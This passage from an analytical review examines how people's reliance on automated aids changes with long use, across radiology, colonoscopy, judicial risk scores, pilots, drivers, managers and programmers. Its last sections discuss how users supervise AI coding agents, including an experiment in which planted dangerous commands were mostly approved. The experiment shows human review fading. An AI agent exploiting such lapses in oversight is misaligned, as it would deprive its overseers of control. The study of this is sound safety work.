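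Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues looked for more evidence in follow-up scans. Of 35,896 patients whose first scan had AI assistance, 1,375 had another within 30 days. When the radiologist had diagnosed a clot that the AI had not flagged, the radiologist and the AI both found nothing in 54% of the second scans. When the radiologist had rejected the AI's flag, both found nothing in 65% of the second scans and both found a clot in 31%. The groups were small, with only 48 patients in the first and 26 in the second.

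The second scan isn't a reliable check on the first. When the radiologist and the AI had both found a clot on the first scan, both found one again in only 36% of second scans. Clots can dissolve with treatment, so a clear scan three weeks later does not mean the first diagnosis was wrong. New clots can also form between scans. The patients who came back were also unusual, since more than 96% of all patients had no second scan within the month.

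Death rates are also inconclusive. The study describes mortality as unchanged, but the share of patients who died within 30 days rose from 4.3% to 5.1%, a difference of more than five standard errors. Deaths within 90 days also rose, while deaths within a year hardly changed. The pandemic and the growing share of emergency patients could easily explain this, so the death rates are not evidence that the AI did harm or that the radiologists' judgement remained sound.

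A smaller study, *Radiologist Interaction with Artificial Intelligence-Generated Preliminary Reports*, did follow the same people. Five radiologists read 756 chest X-rays in seven successive batches, with AI-written draft reports. Their reading time fell from 25.8 seconds to 19.3, and the share of drafts they considered acceptable rose from 54.6% to 60.2%. They may have learned to use the drafts efficiently or begun to read the X-rays less carefully, since either would make them faster and more accepting. Planting errors in the drafts would help distinguish these explanations, provided the errors were equally hard to spot in early and late batches.

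A further problem with records of other clinical alerts, such as warnings about sepsis or drug interactions, is that a doctor's response to an alert can change the outcome. If a doctor gives antibiotics after a sepsis warning and the patient stays well, the warning may have been false or the treatment may have worked. A rising override rate is also hard to interpret, because doctors may be tired of alerts or the hospital may have lowered the threshold and caused more false ones. Interpreting the rate requires knowing how many alerts of each type doctors saw each month and what settings were in use.

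### Performance without the AI

Taking the AI away is another way to find out what long use has done. *Shifts in Pulmonary Nodule Detection After Stopping AI Assistance* followed three senior radiologists who stopped using software that finds nodules (small spots in the lungs) after about 26 months of routine use. Each then reread chest scans they had first reported before the AI arrived, and read them again after three months without it. The set of 980 scans was the same each time.

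| Reading | Scans with at least one reported nodule |
|---|---|
| Original report, before any AI use | 37.8% |
| Reread just after stopping AI | 26.5% |
| Reread after three months without AI | 43.2% |

Most of the difference came from nodules 5 mm or smaller. The patients and radiologists stayed the same, so neither can explain the changes. In that respect, the study is stronger than most comparisons of performance before and after AI.

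But the first reading was part of ordinary clinical work, while the other two were done for research using only the images. The drop from 37.8% to 26.5% could partly reflect missing clinical information, or less care because no patient's treatment depended on the result. Those conditions are less likely to explain the rise to 43.2%, because both rereadings followed the same procedure. Three months of unaided work may have restored the radiologists' search habits. But they had also seen the scans more recently, and may have tried harder or lowered their threshold for reporting a tiny spot. The final rate was well above the original one, which is a little suspicious, since recovery from a loss of skill should by itself only bring the rate back to where it started.

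Nobody established which nodules were real, so more reports could mean better detection or more false alarms. The study also had no comparison group of radiologists who had never used the software and reread their old scans on the same schedule, so it is unclear how much the rereading itself mattered. With only three radiologists, the study gives little evidence of how common the pattern is.

The best-known study of this kind concerns colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes growths called adenomas before they can become cancerous. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations that find at least one adenoma, and doctors with higher rates prevent more cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared this rate over about three months before and three months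 after four Polish centres introduced AI in late 2021. The 19 doctors averaged almost 28 years of experience. After the introduction, the date of the examination determined whether the AI was switched on.

| Period and condition | Examinations | Adenoma detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before the AI, unaided | 795 | 28.4% |
| After the AI arrived, switched off | 648 | 22.4% |
| After the AI arrived, switched on | 734 | 25.3% |

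The unaided rate fell by six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and the fall remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age, sex and reason for examination. They suggest that doctors who were used to the AI became less motivated and less focused without it.

The third row of the table shows that even with the AI on, doctors found adenomas less often than they had without it a few months earlier, though chance could explain that smaller difference. Suppose that the patients in the second period had fewer adenomas. Doctors who had lost no skill might then have found them in 22.4% of unaided examinations, and the AI might have raised that to 25.3%. That relative gain of 13% would not be far from the roughly 20% that Budzyń and colleagues cite from a randomised trial of the same device. Either a loss of skill or a change of patients could therefore explain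 all three figures.

The mix of patients probably changed between the two periods. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, so the centres could accept more people from their waiting lists for diagnostic examinations. The number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge this as a possible confounder. Patients in the second period were also slightly younger, and the reason for the examination was unknown for more than a third of patients in both periods.

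Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, suggests that the heavier workload may have tired the doctors or left them less time. This is possible, but the count covers only diagnostic examinations. If doctors did the extra examinations in hours they had previously spent on screening, their total workload may have risen much less than the number of diagnostic examinations did.

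Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, also points to differences between the patients that statistical adjustment may not have removed, and notes that the study lacks data on withdrawal time, which is how long the doctor takes to draw the camera back through the bowel. A quicker withdrawal leaves less time to find adenomas. If doctors did speed up, the reason would matter. They might have had more patients to see, or they might have come to expect the AI to catch whatever they missed.

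Other results in the study are also ambiguous. Less watchful doctors should find fewer adenomas in patients who have several, but the average among patients with at least one barely changed, from 1.91 before to 1.92 after. These averages are uncertain enough that a modest fall is still possible. The number of advanced adenomas per examination also hardly changed. Centres that started with higher detection rates had larger falls, which could be regression to the mean, since unusually good months tend to be followed by more ordinary ones.

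Budzyń and colleagues studied four similar centres that all introduced the AI within three weeks of each other, so they could not check whether detection also fell that winter at centres without AI. In a later reply to letters about the study, three of its investigators called the work "hypothesis-generating" and asked for trials to test whether the effect is real.

Earlier trials may have exaggerated the benefits of AI if using it had made the doctors in the comparison groups worse at working without it. Comparing separate hospitals is one way to avoid that problem. *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (Calafiore, 2026) describes such a study of more than 334,000 colonoscopies in the US Veterans Health Administration. The study compared 42 randomly selected facilities that received AI devices with 97 control facilities, and found that AI increased detection whatever the doctor's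 skill. This makes it less likely that the benefit appears only because the comparison groups were deskilled, but it doesn't show how well the doctors who received the AI would perform without it.

The benefit may vary between hospitals, however. Zhou describes a three-month trial at her own institution in which detection was 40.1% with AI and 41.8% without it, a difference that was not significant. A doctor who moved between hospitals could therefore have good reason to trust a similar aid more in one than in the other.

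### Lost skill and lost habits

Three months may be too short for experienced doctors to lose much skill. According to Ynetnews' *AI use in colonoscopies may erode doctors’ tumor detection skills, study finds*, Osmani doubts that they did and suggests they may instead have behaved differently when the AI was off. A doctor who has stopped searching thoroughly may recover after a reminder or a few weeks without the AI, while one who can no longer recognise a subtle adenoma needs training.

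Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter about the Polish study, argue that doctors may also be shifting their attention. If AI reliably finds polyps, a doctor might watch each frame less closely and focus more on exposing hidden parts of the bowel or deciding what to do about a growth. In their view, this becomes unsafe when hospitals fail to preserve the skills doctors need if the AI is absent or wrong. They recommend that hospitals measure performance with and without AI separately and schedule regular work with it switched off.

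Any loss of unaided skill also changes how much a worker should rely on the aid. Take the earlier example of an aid that is right in 90% of yes-or-no cases, with a worker whose errors are independent of the aid's. If the worker's own accuracy falls, the figures change as follows:

| Worker's unaided accuracy | Disagreements per 1,000 cases | Share of disagreements in which the aid is right | Accuracy if the better answer always wins |
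|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 260 | 69% | 98% |
| 70% | 340 | 79% | 97% |
| 60% | 420 | 86% | 96% |

As a worker's skill declines, deferring to the aid becomes the right choice more often, even if the aid hasn't improved and earlier deference caused the decline. A researcher who compared the worker's reliance only with their present ability might conclude that it was well calibrated, and miss that the worker now gets 30% of cases wrong when the aid is unavailable. A worker who doesn't notice the decline will override the aid too often.

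The last column of the table falls only slightly because it assumes that worker and aid keep making mistakes in different cases. Long use could weaken that assumption. Budzyń and colleagues cite an experiment in which people's eyes moved less during colonoscopy when AI was marking polyps. If doctors come to look mainly where the software points, they will tend to miss the same polyps it misses, and so add less to it. An overall detection rate would not show this change, so researchers would have to test whether doctors still find the polyps that the AI misses.

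## What studies of judges, pilots, drivers and managers have found

Radiologists in the embolism study rejected fewer of the AI's flags as the years passed. Judges in two American states, by contrast, followed risk scores less over time. These scores rank defendants by how likely they are to miss a court date or commit another crime. The decline may not mean that the judges lost trust in the scores, because they had other reasons to stop following them.

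### The decline in Kentucky and Virginia

In 2011 Kentucky passed a law requiring judges to consider a risk score when making bail decisions. Stevenson studied the law's effects in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action*, using records of more than a million criminal cases. Judges changed how they set bail, but the number of people released before trial rose only slightly, and the changes faded as judges returned to their earlier habits. According to The Intercept's (2020) account of the research, releases without bail rose by 13 percentage points in the months after the law took effect, but more than half of that gain had disappeared by the beginning of 2016.

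The decline may have had causes other than judges' opinion of the score. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (Esthappan, 2024) links it to fading official support for the tool. Kentucky also switched to a different risk tool in 2013, so judges at the end of the period were responding to different scores than judges at the start. Stevenson found that missed court dates and crime before trial rose along with releases, which may have made some judges more cautious. But releasing more people will usually lead to more missed court dates even if the score ranks everyone correctly, so the increase doesn't show that the score was poor.

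Virginia introduced its score at a later stage, sentencing. From July 2002, a probation officer or prosecutor added up points for people convicted of drug, theft or fraud offences for whom the sentencing guidelines recommended jail or prison. If the total fell below a cutoff, they ticked a box recommending an alternative punishment, such as probation. The state hoped to divert the least risky quarter of these offenders. Judges were free to ignore the recommendation.

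Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, measured the box's influence with a regression discontinuity, comparing defendants just below the cutoff with those just above it. The two groups had almost the same scores, and the researchers found no jump at the cutoff in age, criminal record or recommended sentence, so a jump in punishment there is probably due to the box. Defendants just below the cutoff were six percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23% shorter.

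This difference isolates the box's influence, which an agreement rate does not. But it applies only to defendants near the cutoff, and a judge may respond differently to someone with a very low score.

Stevenson and Doleac repeated the comparison for overlapping two-year periods to see whether the box's influence lasted. The difference in sentences was largest in the first period, fiscal years 2003 and 2004, and had already shrunk in the next, 2004 and 2005. In most later periods the 95% confidence interval included zero. The influence may have continued in those periods, but two years of cases were no longer enough to detect it.

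The first two periods both include 2004, so the drop between them comes from replacing 2003 with 2005. Fiscal year 2005 was also the first after Virginia raised the cutoff by three points. From then on, the comparison involved people with slightly higher scores, and judges may always have been less willing to follow the box for them.

Stevenson and Doleac also measured the share of low-risk defendants whom judges diverted from jail or prison, which fell from 45–50% in the early years to 35–40% in the later ones. Raising the cutoff probably explains little of this, since it affected few defendants. But the early years include a pilot in six judicial circuits that used a different version of the score. This share, unlike the difference at the cutoff, would also fall if judges became harsher towards everyone but gave the score as much attention as before.

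It is also unclear whose behaviour changed. Almost nine in ten felony convictions in Virginia came from guilty pleas, and in many of these the prosecutor and defence had agreed a sentence for the judge to approve. The change may therefore have come from prosecutors giving the score less weight in plea bargaining. Both measures pool all the judges in each period, so turnover among judges could explain part of the fall, as it could among the radiologists.

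### Aims that the score did not serve

Youth counts heavily against a defendant in Virginia's score. Being under 30 adds 13 points, while five or more earlier spells in jail or prison add only nine. This is sound as a prediction, because young people reoffend more often. But courts have long treated young offenders more leniently because they see them as less mature and so less to blame.

Among defendants with the same score and the same recommended sentence, Virginia's judges were six to seven percentage points more likely to divert those under 23, whether or not the score recommended diversion. They were also more likely to divert women and unemployed people. Stevenson and Doleac (2024) call these departures "suggestive of alternative objectives".

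A judge can fully accept a risk score and still override the recommendation based on it. Suppose a judge is willing to jail an adult whose chance of a new felony is above 15%, but requires a chance above 25% for anyone under 23. The judge will jail a 40-year-old with an 18% chance and give probation to a 21-year-old with a 20% chance. If the recommendation based on the score is jail for both, the second decision is an override, even though the judge accepted both predictions. To detect lost trust, a researcher would need to ask the judge how likely each defendant is to reoffend, before and after seeing the score. If the estimate moves towards the score but the sentence does not, the judge trusts the score but has a different aim from the one behind the recommendation.

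Judges might instead have overridden the score because they could predict reoffending better than it did. Stevenson and Doleac tested this by building their own risk score with machine learning. If judges were correcting the official score's mistakes, their overrides should have favoured people whom the new score rated as safer, but the overrides were unrelated to the new score. Because the new score used the same kind of records as the old one, the test could not detect anything a judge learned from seeing the defendant in court.

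According to *Judging Risk*, an article in the California Law Review, American jurisdictions began in the mid-1970s to base sentences less on risk and more on what offenders deserve for what they have done. A judge who sentences offenders according to what they deserve has little use for even an accurate forecast of risk.

Judges' other aims do not justify every override. In Virginia and Kentucky, part of what looks like independent judgement was unequal treatment of Black and white defendants. Virginia's judges were about three percentage points less likely to divert high-scoring Black defendants than white defendants with similar scores and recommended sentences. In Kentucky, Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, found that lenient recommendations widened the gap in lenient bail between Black and white defendants with identical scores.

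A conflict of aims explains why judges often departed from the score, but not as well why they did so more over time. Judges preferred leniency towards the young before the score arrived, so this preference could explain the increase only if something had limited its effect at first. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that the score was more prominent when it was new and that training sessions reminded judges to use it. Once the reminders stopped, judges may have returned to their earlier preference. Stevenson and Doleac also suggest that judges tried the score and did not find it useful.

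If that is right, it may have been reasonable for judges to use the score less. The score sorted people by risk, and among those who avoided jail and prison, the tenth rated riskiest were about 14 percentage points more likely to be convicted of a new felony within three years than the tenth rated safest. But it explained less than 2% of the variation in who reoffended, and the researchers' own score did no better. Judges already had much of the information it used, such as the defendant's age and criminal record. Introducing the score did not reliably reduce reoffending, so there is no sign that judges lost much by using it less.

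It is hard to say what calibrated trust in this score would have been, because neither the front page nor the worksheets behind it gave the likelihood of reoffending. The front page showed a ticked or empty box, and the worksheets gave a number that ranked the defendant against others. A judge could think the ranking was accurate and still not know whether "low risk" meant a 2% or a 20% chance.

People can also use an aid more than its designers intended for reasons other than trust, as judges did with Virginia's score for sex offenders. The state designed the score only to permit longer sentences for people with high scores. But after the state introduced it, people convicted of rape were five percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences fell by about 24%. Defendants just above the cutoff got longer sentences than those just below it, so the overall fall must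 have come from greater leniency towards people with low scores. Several judges told Stevenson and Doleac that a low score made leniency safer for them, because they could point to it if the person committed another crime.

### The reasons judges give

Esthappan interviewed 27 judges in four large American courts between July 2022 and July 2023 about how they used risk scores in pretrial hearings. These hearings often last about five minutes, and judges may receive the file only as the case begins. One judge, whom Esthappan calls Brown, likes to find out why a defendant has a high score before agreeing with it. But he finds the score most useful when he has just rushed into court and has no time to read anything else. He therefore relies on it most when he has little chance to check it, which doesn't necessarily mean he trusts it more at those times.

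Judges also overrode scores because they knew something relevant that the score left out. Judge Garcia described a 62-year-old charged with possessing a tenth of a gram of crack, whose high score came from a long criminal record and, she thought, exaggerated the risk. In another case, which Esthappan watched, she detained a man with a low score because he had used a high-capacity magazine in a gun. The scores did not count weapons. An override of this kind can be right even if the judge and the designers of the score want the same thing. Nobody knows whether Garcia was right in either case, and nobody could learn what the second man would have done if released.

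Some judges used the score to justify their decisions publicly. One said he sometimes cited it when he wanted to release someone whom a victim wanted locked up. In the hearings Esthappan observed, judges often began by announcing that a validated risk assessment guided their decisions, then said they were making particular rulings "despite" the score. Court transcripts would therefore be a poor guide to what influenced them.

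In a national survey that Esthappan describes, 79% of judges said they always or often made decisions consistent with a score's recommendations, but only 63% said they always or often agreed with the scores. So at least 16% of the judges often followed scores they did not often agree with.

Fear of public criticism also gives judges a lopsided view of the score's mistakes. Suppose a court releases 100 people with low scores, and ten of them commit a new crime. It detains another 100 with high scores, of whom 60 would have committed no crime if released. The ten new crimes may reach the news, but nobody can see which detentions were unnecessary. A judge who learns only from visible mistakes will come to distrust recommendations to release and overtrust recommendations to detain, even though the recommendations to detain are wrong six times as often here.

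In Pennsylvania, by contrast, judges had little trust in their sentencing tool to begin with. The state introduced it in July 2020, after years of public objections that it would reinforce racial bias. In response, officials had removed the risk score from what judges saw. For defendants at low or high risk, judges saw only a small box with the words "Additional Information", which advised them to order a background report. Pruss (2023), in *Ghosting the Machine*, interviewed 15 judges and found that only two regularly consulted the tool. Neither could remember a case in which it had affected their decision.

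The judges mainly complained that the tool was useless. They already had settled habits about when to order reports, and nearly half found the reports unhelpful. A report could take 60 days or more, and one judge refused to keep a defendant in jail for another eight weeks on a computer program's recommendation. Several judges did not know where the recommendation appeared. One could not believe that the county used such a tool and telephoned a supervising judge during the interview.

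About half of the judges worried that a formula would ignore the defendant's humanity, and others worried about bias. Pruss found that this distrust was usually a secondary reason for not using the tool, which judges mentioned when she asked about concerns. Most of the judges wanted more data at sentencing, and even those enthusiastic about other risk tools ignored this one. Only 17% of the judges she approached took part, and they were probably more interested in risk assessment than most, so other judges may have used the tool even less. The state's own analysis also found no change in how often judges ordered reports.

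Pruss and Esthappan each spoke to most of their judges only once, so their interviews can't directly explain the decline in Kentucky or Virginia. But the interviews do show why a low rate of use is weak evidence of distrust. To interpret a low rate, a researcher needs to know whether workers saw the output, whether it concerned a decision they were willing to change, and what problems following it would have caused them.

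### Pilots and the stories they hear

Judges learn from other judges' cases as well as their own. One told Esthappan that when a released defendant hurts someone and the story reaches the news, every judge thinks it could have been them. Esthappan also cites Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), who found that judges departed from risk scores in a harsher direction after events such as the arrest of an unrelated released defendant for a violent crime, even though the event gave them almost no new information about the score's accuracy.

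Fighter pilots must rely on other people's experience even more. In 2014 the US Air Force began equipping its F-16s with an automatic ground collision avoidance system, which compares the aircraft's path with a map of the terrain. If a crash is imminent and the pilot has not reacted, the system takes control, rolls the aircraft upright and pulls it up. Few pilots will ever need the system, so most can learn only from colleagues, training or accident reports that it saves lives.

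A pilot is more likely to personally experience a nuisance activation, in which the system takes over when there is no danger, than a rescue. Because real emergencies are so rare, nuisance activations could far outnumber rescues even at a low rate, so designers made the system wait until the last moment to act. *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2016) found that test pilots' trust depended on freedom from nuisance activations, a recovery manoeuvre like the one a pilot would choose, and training that demonstrated the system's reliability.

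In *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust*, Ho, Sadler and colleagues (2017) report the first year of interviews with operational F-16 pilots, who were asked how their opinions of the system had developed and what stories they had heard. Pilots generally accepted the system but remained somewhat sceptical, and they trusted it partly because it had saved lives. Some blamed faults on the aircraft's hardware rather than on the system, so those faults would not have reduced their trust in it. Pilots also said that an activation did not damage a colleague's reputation. People who fear embarrassment may hide such events, and then others can't learn from them.

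Ho and colleagues concluded that pilots trusted the system appropriately. Interviews can only partly support this, because they do not compare each pilot's expectations with what the system would do in particular situations. They also rely on pilots' memories of how their opinions changed, and a pilot who now trusts the system may forget how much they once doubted it.

A separate survey, *Comparing Trust in Auto-GCAS Between Experienced and Novice Air Force Pilots* (2017), found that the two groups trusted the system about equally, but novices reported being more prone to complacency. The survey compared different people rather than following the same pilots as they gained experience, so it doesn't show that experience makes pilots less complacent. The more complacent pilots may leave, or older pilots may have habits from years of flying without the system that today's novices will never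 acquire.

### Drivers and managers

Gig drivers choose their own hours and can see how much they earned, so they get feedback much sooner than judges do. In *Missing Pieces*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied 51 gig drivers using an AI tool that recommended work schedules. Participants used it on seven days within two weeks, and the researchers randomised which of four displays of uncertainty the drivers saw. Both the drivers' first impressions of the tool's accuracy and their later experience affected their trust. Displays increased trust when they presented uncertainty in terms that suited the drivers' task.

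Randomisation makes the comparison of displays more convincing than if drivers had chosen their own. But four equal groups would have had only about 13 drivers each. A simple comparison of two groups that size has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 1.1 standard deviations, which is very large, and a lower chance of detecting anything smaller. Repeated measurements improve these chances somewhat, but the study could still have missed smaller effects.

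The rise in trust is also hard to judge, because a display of uncertainty should make drivers trust good forecasts more and poor ones less. The study measured how much drivers intended to rely on the tool, which can differ from how much they actually do. However, unlike the court studies, it followed the same people in their own work.

Companies often hold years of records of both what software recommended and what managers decided. *Believing in Analytics* (Caro and de Tejada Cuenca, 2023) used records from seven clearance sales at the fashion retailer Zara, where software recommended price cuts and managers could set different prices. Managers followed the recommendations more closely when the software predicted that a product would sell out before the sale ended. Caro and de Tejada Cuenca suggest that managers paid most attention to stock and sales, which they could easily see, while the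 software was designed to maximise revenue.

This conflict of aims resembles the one in Virginia, but Zara could address it. Two changes that drew managers' attention to revenue led them to follow the recommendations more often, and revenue rose. The managers may have begun to care about the revenue the software was designed to increase, without trusting its forecasts any more than before. A company can reasonably decide that its managers should pursue revenue, but it is much less clear that a state should want its judges to stop caring about a defendant's youth.

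Overrides can also become less frequent because developers have adapted the aid to the workers. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Predicting Human Discretion to Adjust Algorithmic Prescription*, studied warehouses of the Chinese company Alibaba, where packers get instructions from software on which box to use. Packers departed from the instructions for 5.8% of packages, sometimes because they knew of a better solution and sometimes because the instructions were too difficult to carry out exactly. The researchers built a new version that predicted when packers would switch to a larger box and changed the instructions for those packages in advance.

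They then assigned orders at random to the old or the new version. Among the packages that the new version targeted, the share that packers moved to a larger box fell from 29.5% to 23.8%, and average packing time fell by 4.5%. Because the assignment was random, a change in packers' general trust could not explain the difference. If the company had introduced the new version everywhere and watched its override rate, it would have seen a similar decline and might have concluded that its packers had learned to trust the software.

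## What is known about people who work with language models and AI agents over time

People who work with language models have more options than a warehouse packer, who either uses the box the software chose or picks another. They can accept a paragraph, rewrite half of it and delete the rest the next day. People who use an AI agent, which is a language model with tools for actions such as editing files or running commands, must also decide how closely to watch it work.

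Most of the long-term evidence comes from programmers and dates from late 2022 to mid-2026. In that time, coding tools went from completing lines to carrying out whole tasks, so findings from 2024 may not apply to the tools people use now.

### How programmers supervise an agent

The most detailed records come from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models and a coding agent called Claude Code. When Anthropic collected these records, in late 2025 and early 2026, the agent's default settings required users to approve each action. Users could turn on automatic approval, and they could also interrupt the agent while it worked. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), published that February, compares newer and more experienced users on both:

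| Measure | Newer users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions in which the agent ran without any manual approval | About 20% (under 50 sessions) | Over 40% (by 750 sessions) |
| Turns in which the user interrupted the agent | About 5% (around 10 sessions) | About 9% |

A turn begins when Claude starts working and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. The figures combine several Claude models, including Opus 4.5, that succeeded one another during the study.

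People who approve more actions automatically also interrupt the agent more. A user who approves each step can refuse a bad command before it runs, and so has little reason to interrupt. Once approval is automatic, interrupting becomes the main way to stop the agent. Anthropic concludes that experienced users move from approving each action to watching the work and stepping in when necessary.

That change alone would explain the whole rise in interruptions only under fairly extreme conditions. Suppose users interrupt at one fixed rate when they approve each step and at another when approval is automatic, and that both kinds of session have the same number of turns. For the overall rate to rise from 5% to 9% as automatic sessions go from 20% to 40%, the two rates would have to be 1% and 21%:

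0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 21% = 5%

0.6 × 1% + 0.4 × 21% = 9%

A gap that large is possible, but experienced users probably also interrupt more often within at least one kind of session. They may have learned when to step in, or, as Anthropic suggests, they may be giving the agent harder tasks. Separate interruption rates for the two kinds of session would help show which explanation is right.

Anthropic acknowledges that the default settings also make the rise in automatic approval harder to interpret. A programmer who trusted Claude completely on the first day might still approve every command by hand for weeks before finding the setting that turns off the prompts. Part of the rise from 20% to 40% may come from people learning how to configure the product.

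The most experienced users were also unusually heavy users. The comparison includes only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published it 152 days later, so anyone who reached 750 sessions averaged about five a day. People who disliked the agent are unlikely to have used it that much, so the comparison could show a rise even if no individual changed. A later Anthropic analysis covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026, but these came from about 235,000 people. That is an average of fewer than two sessions per person, which is too few to show how individuals changed.

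### What an interruption means

Neither figure shows whether users interrupted at the right times. An interruption can stop a serious mistake or disrupt good work, and a turn that nobody interrupts can still contain an unnoticed error. Experienced users interrupted 9% of turns, and whether they should have interrupted more depends on how many of the other 91% went wrong.

Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 interruptions by their apparent cause. In 32%, users supplied missing technical context or a correction. In another 17%, Claude was slow, had stalled or was doing too much. Users also stopped it because they had enough help to continue alone (7%), wanted to take the next step themselves (7%) or had changed their requirements (5%). Many interruptions were therefore not attempts to correct an error, including some in the largest group, where users added missing context.

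Among Anthropic's own staff, the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. This doesn't contradict the rise among outside users. The staff figure measures interventions per session over a period in which the agent improved, while the outside figure measures interruptions per turn and compares people with different amounts of experience. For example, a user who interrupts 9% of turns in a 30-turn session intervenes about three times, which is fewer than the five interventions of a user who interrupts 5% of turns in a 100-turn session.

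Anthropic also argues that users give its models less freedom than the models can handle, which would be a form of under-reliance. The longest 0.1% of turns lasted at least about 25 minutes in October 2025 and over 45 minutes in January 2026. METR, an organisation that tests AI capabilities, had estimated that Opus 4.5 could complete tasks that would take a person nearly five hours, with a 50% success rate. That estimate is based on how long a person would need, not how long the agent runs, and Anthropic itself says that the two figures are not directly comparable. Whether to leave an agent alone with a task that it fails half the time also depends on how serious a failure would be and how easily the user would notice it. The gap between the figures therefore doesn't show that programmers are too cautious.

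The company was studying its own product, and it benefits if customers are comfortable supervising the agent less. Privacy rules prevented its researchers from reading the sessions, so the reported reasons for interrupting rely on Claude's own judgement. The counts of approvals and interruptions depend much less on interpretation.

### How carefully people approve each step

Approving every action protects users only if they read what they approve. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reported that users approved 97% of requests to run a command or take another action, but rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented before starting work. Anthropic takes the high approval rate as a sign that many people click through out of habit.

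The approval rate alone can't show this. If only one command in 100 should be refused, a perfectly careful reviewer will approve 99%. The difference between approval rates for commands and plans is also hard to interpret, because users may reject a plan just because they prefer another approach, but they have little preference about most single commands.

Anthropic's experiment provides better evidence because the researchers knew which request testers should refuse. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers, who thought they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% among testers who had already seen 50 or more requests.

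For comparison, someone who refused 3% of all requests at random would catch 3% of the dangerous ones. If the testers refused safe commands about as often as ordinary users refuse requests, they could tell dangerous commands from safe ones somewhat at first, but hardly at all after 50 requests.

The testers worked in an artificial environment, where a bad command could not harm their own code. Programmers with a real database to lose might read more carefully. Each tester also saw only one dangerous command, so the fall from 17% to 5% compares different people, and those who got through 50 requests may have clicked quickly from the start. Even if attention does fade within a session, it may not decline over months, because a programmer may be alert again the next morning.

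Anthropic published these results while announcing that an automated check would replace most approval requests, so it had a reason to emphasise the weakness of human review. Still, the result is plausible. If users had already stopped reading the requests, they give up little protection by switching to automatic approval. It is unclear whether watching the agent and interrupting it protects them any better. Researchers could test this with the same method, by planting dangerous actions in automatically approved sessions and recording how often users stop them in time.

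Many users had already reduced the number of permission requests they saw. According to Anthropic, as of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that approved some commands in advance, and most of those users had a rule broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skipped permission checks. As people add such rules, the mix of commands that still need approval changes, so the approval rate can change even if people review requests as carefully as before.

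On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made the automated check the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans. After that, a new user could let the agent run without approving each step even if they had never decided to trust it, so rates of automatic approval from before and after the change are not comparable.

### Developer logs and developers' own accounts

*Evolving with AI* (Sergeyuk, Huang and colleagues, 2026) analysed an older set of logs that covers a longer period, from October 2022, the month before ChatGPT's release, to October 2024. The logs came from 800 programmers who used JetBrains code editors. Half had used JetBrains AI Assistant at least once in every month from April to October 2024, and the other half had never used it. The assistant offered code completion, chat and code generation, and the logs predate the widespread use of agents.

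The researchers also surveyed 62 professional developers who had used AI for coding, asking how their work had changed since they started using it. The table shows their answers next to the average monthly change in the closest measure from the logs.

| Survey question | Said it had increased | Measure in the logs | AI users, per month | Non-users, per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Productivity | 82% | Characters typed | +587 | +75 |
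| Code quality | 48% | Debugging sessions started | No significant trend | −0.46 |
| Editing own code | 44% | Deletions | +102 | +7.6 |
| Using code from outside sources | 37% | Pastes from outside the editor | +1 | +0.4 |
| Switching between tasks | 26% | Returns to the editor window | +6.4 | −7.6 |

About half of the developers said that their editing and task switching had not changed, but the logs showed that both had increased among AI users. Sergeyuk and colleagues conclude that AI changes work in ways developers often don't notice, and they attribute the gap to the limits of human self-assessment.

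But the survey and the logs cover different people. The 62 developers surveyed used various tools, most often ChatGPT, and only 23 used the JetBrains assistant. Their answers could be accurate even though the people in the logs changed. The paired measures also differ, since more debugging may mean worse code or more thorough testing.

A better test compares people's beliefs with their behaviour. Becker and colleagues (2025), cited by Sergeyuk and colleagues, found that developers took 19% longer when they used AI assistants, contrary to the developers' own estimates. The study used AI tools from early 2025, and the size of the effect may well differ with current ones.

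The logs contain weak evidence that AI users revised more. For every 100 extra characters they typed, they made about 17 extra deletions, compared with about ten for non-users. But deletions are a poor measure of how carefully programmers checked the AI's output, because one deletion can remove a single letter or a whole block of code, and the logs don't show whether an edit was to the AI's code or the programmer's own.

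It is also unclear how much of the change came from AI. The trends start in October 2022, but the study required regular use of the assistant only from April 2024, so the trends may include months both before and after a programmer adopted it. The study left out anyone who tried the assistant and stopped using it. Sergeyuk and colleagues note that the AI users were generally more active in the editor and may have differed in motivation or experience, so they describe the differences between the groups as associations.

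In the survey, 61% of developers said they relied on AI more than when they first adopted it, and 15% said they relied on it less. Relying on it more doesn't necessarily mean they trusted it more. One regular user with three to five years of experience said AI-written code made them "more paranoid", and described checking it three times and still feeling uneasy.

Programmers may also accept code only as a draft. Sahoo and colleagues (2024), cited by Sergeyuk and colleagues, studied a code-generation service and found that programmers later deleted 18% of the suggested code they had accepted and heavily rewrote another 7%. Measuring reliance by acceptance alone would have included this quarter of the accepted code.

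### Office workers

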